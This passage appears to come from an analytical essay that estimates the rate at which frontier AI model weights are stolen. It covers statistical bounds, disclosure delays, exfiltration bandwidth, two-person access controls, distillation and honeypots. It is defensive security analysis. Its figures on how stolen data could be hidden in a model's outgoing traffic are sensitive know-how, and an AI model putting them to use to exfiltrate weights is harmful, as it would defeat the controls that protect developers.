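Suppose, for illustration, that the record covers 20 company-years, such as five companies for four years. At a theft rate of r per company-year, the chance of seeing no thefts is exp(−20r). The highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is the solution to

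exp(−20r) = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/20 = 0.15.

At that rate, the chance of a theft from at least one of the five companies within a year is 1 − exp(−5 × 0.15), or about 53%. This is an upper limit with 95% confidence, not a forecast.

The limit rises if some thefts stay secret. If a share q of thefts becomes known, the rate of known thefts is q × r, and the limit on r becomes 0.15/q. The last column of the table gives the average forecast for someone who considered every possible rate equally plausible before looking at the record. For five companies, that average is 5/(20q + 5).

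| Share of thefts that come to light | Upper limit on r | Upper limit for five companies in a year | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 | 53% | 20% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 92% | 45% |
| 10% | 1.5 | 99.9% | 71% |

The average forecast depends heavily on its starting assumption. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to low rates, lowers the 20% to 11%. The last column also approaches 100% as q falls to zero. A record in which nobody can see thefts contains no information, so this result comes entirely from the starting assumption that very high rates were plausible.

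Delays in disclosure would also raise the limit. The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's forum was not publicly reported until more than a year later. If every theft took two years to become public, only the first two of the four years, or ten company-years, would be informative. The limit would then rise to 0.3 thefts per company-year, or a 78% chance of at least one theft among the five companies in a year.

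The calculation also assumes a constant theft rate, but the models have become far more valuable. If the rate had doubled every year, four years without a known theft would still be compatible with a 96% chance of at least one theft in the fifth. Better security could instead have lowered the rate, and the record is too short to show whether it rose or fell.

The count of zero depends on what counts as theft. RAND reports that the weights of a leading model had leaked at least once by 2024, and perhaps twice, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. In both cases, the developer had shared the weights with selected outsiders, so neither leak required a state to break in. If both leaks had occurred within the 20 company-years, the measured rate of lost weights would be 0.1 per company-year, which implies a 39% chance that at least one of five companies would lose weights in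 a given year.

### Why weights may be easier to guard than other secrets

Faster detection reduces the harm from most breaches, but when weights are stolen it helps only if the company notices before the copy is complete, because the company can't get the copy back. Defenders have some time because the files are large. RAND puts frontier models in the range of terabytes.

The time a thief needs to copy a file is its size divided by the speed at which data can leave. At one gigabit per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about four and a half hours. At one megabit per second, it would take six months, which gives the company a much better chance to notice. A ten-kilobyte research insight would leave in less than a tenth of a second even at the slower speed, so limits on outgoing data do almost nothing to protect insights.

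A company can limit outgoing data only so far, because its models have to send answers to customers. If a service produces a million tokens per second at four bytes each, a thief who could hide stolen data in 1% of that traffic would need about 19 months to copy the two terabytes of weights. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut that to under five months, though the stolen model would be somewhat worse. The company therefore also has to check that outgoing traffic contains only what it should, and prevent anyone from leaving the building with a copy on a drive.

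Few people need to read the full weights, since most staff can work with a model through software that doesn't let them copy it. Suppose that 0.5% of staff are spies, the rate Dean took from the Manhattan Project. If 20 people can copy the weights on their own, the chance that at least one is a spy is about 10%. If any copy requires two people's approval, an insider theft requires at least two spies among the 20, and the chance falls to about 0.4%. These figures assume that spies join independently, but a government could recruit two colleagues, or recruit one and hack the other's computer.

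Anthropic uses both kinds of protection. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, and hourly logins for the most powerful accounts. But the company redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the two-person rule, for example, covers every copy of the weights.

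A rival may not need the weights if it can learn enough from the model's answers. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling leading American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies collected billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

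RAND included distillation among its 38 routes. If the agencies' accusation is right, and copying a model's abilities counts as theft, the count of thefts is no longer zero. But distillation produces an imitation, which may lack some of the original's abilities. The developer can also make distillation less effective. Anthropic, for example, shortens and rewords the reasoning that some of its models show to users. When it trained other models on the resulting transcripts, they gained clearly less skill at coding and hacking, though the results for biology were mixed. The company described these defences as "not yet highly robust".

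Distillation probably makes states less eager to steal weights, since it is cheaper and less risky than a break-in. By the same reasoning, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal to grow as companies verify customers more strictly and make distillation harder. Attempted thefts could therefore rise after distillation falls, and past theft rates would not reflect that increase.

### Evidence that would narrow the estimate

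More years without a theft would lower the limit only slowly. Five companies would need 30 years without one to bring it down to 0.02 thefts per company-year, even if every theft became known.

Finding out what share of intrusions companies notice would help more. Intelligence agencies sometimes learn about an intrusion from the attacker's side. If they knew of ten intrusions at AI companies and the companies had independently noticed three, that would suggest a detection rate of about 30%. The 95% confidence interval would run from 7% to 65%, and the agencies' cases might not be typical. Still, this would be better than a guess, and the agencies could publish the two totals without naming a company or a source.

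Companies could also count intruders who got only part of the way to the weights, because these are more common than completed thefts. RAND recommends honeypots, which are decoys that expose intruders, from security level 3 up. A file of fake weights would work well as a honeypot at an AI company. No employee has a reason to open it, so any attempt to copy it would reveal an intruder whom other monitoring might have missed.

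With such counts, a forecaster could estimate the stages of a theft separately:

thefts per company-year = intrusions × share that reach the research cluster × share of those that copy the weights.

Suppose five companies recorded 40 intrusions in a year, an average of eight each, and two of the 40 reached a research cluster. Suppose also that government hackers, starting from inside such a cluster, failed to copy the weights in all 30 staged attempts, which would put the upper limit on their success rate at about 10%. The upper limit on thefts would then be about 8 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.04 per company-year, well below the 0.15 from the simple count. But the 5% share of intrusions that reached a cluster is based on only two cases, and the true share could be as high as 16%, which would raise the limit to 0.13. Undetected intrusions would raise it further.

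Historians could improve the comparison with older secrets by choosing cases before checking whether the secrets were stolen. They could list every secret weapons programme in a country's budget for a particular year, including the little-known ones, then search the rival country's archives for signs that its spies had obtained the designs. If 50 programmes had each lasted ten years and spies had stolen from 25 of them, the rate would be about 0.05 thefts per programme-year, with a margin of error of roughly 40%.
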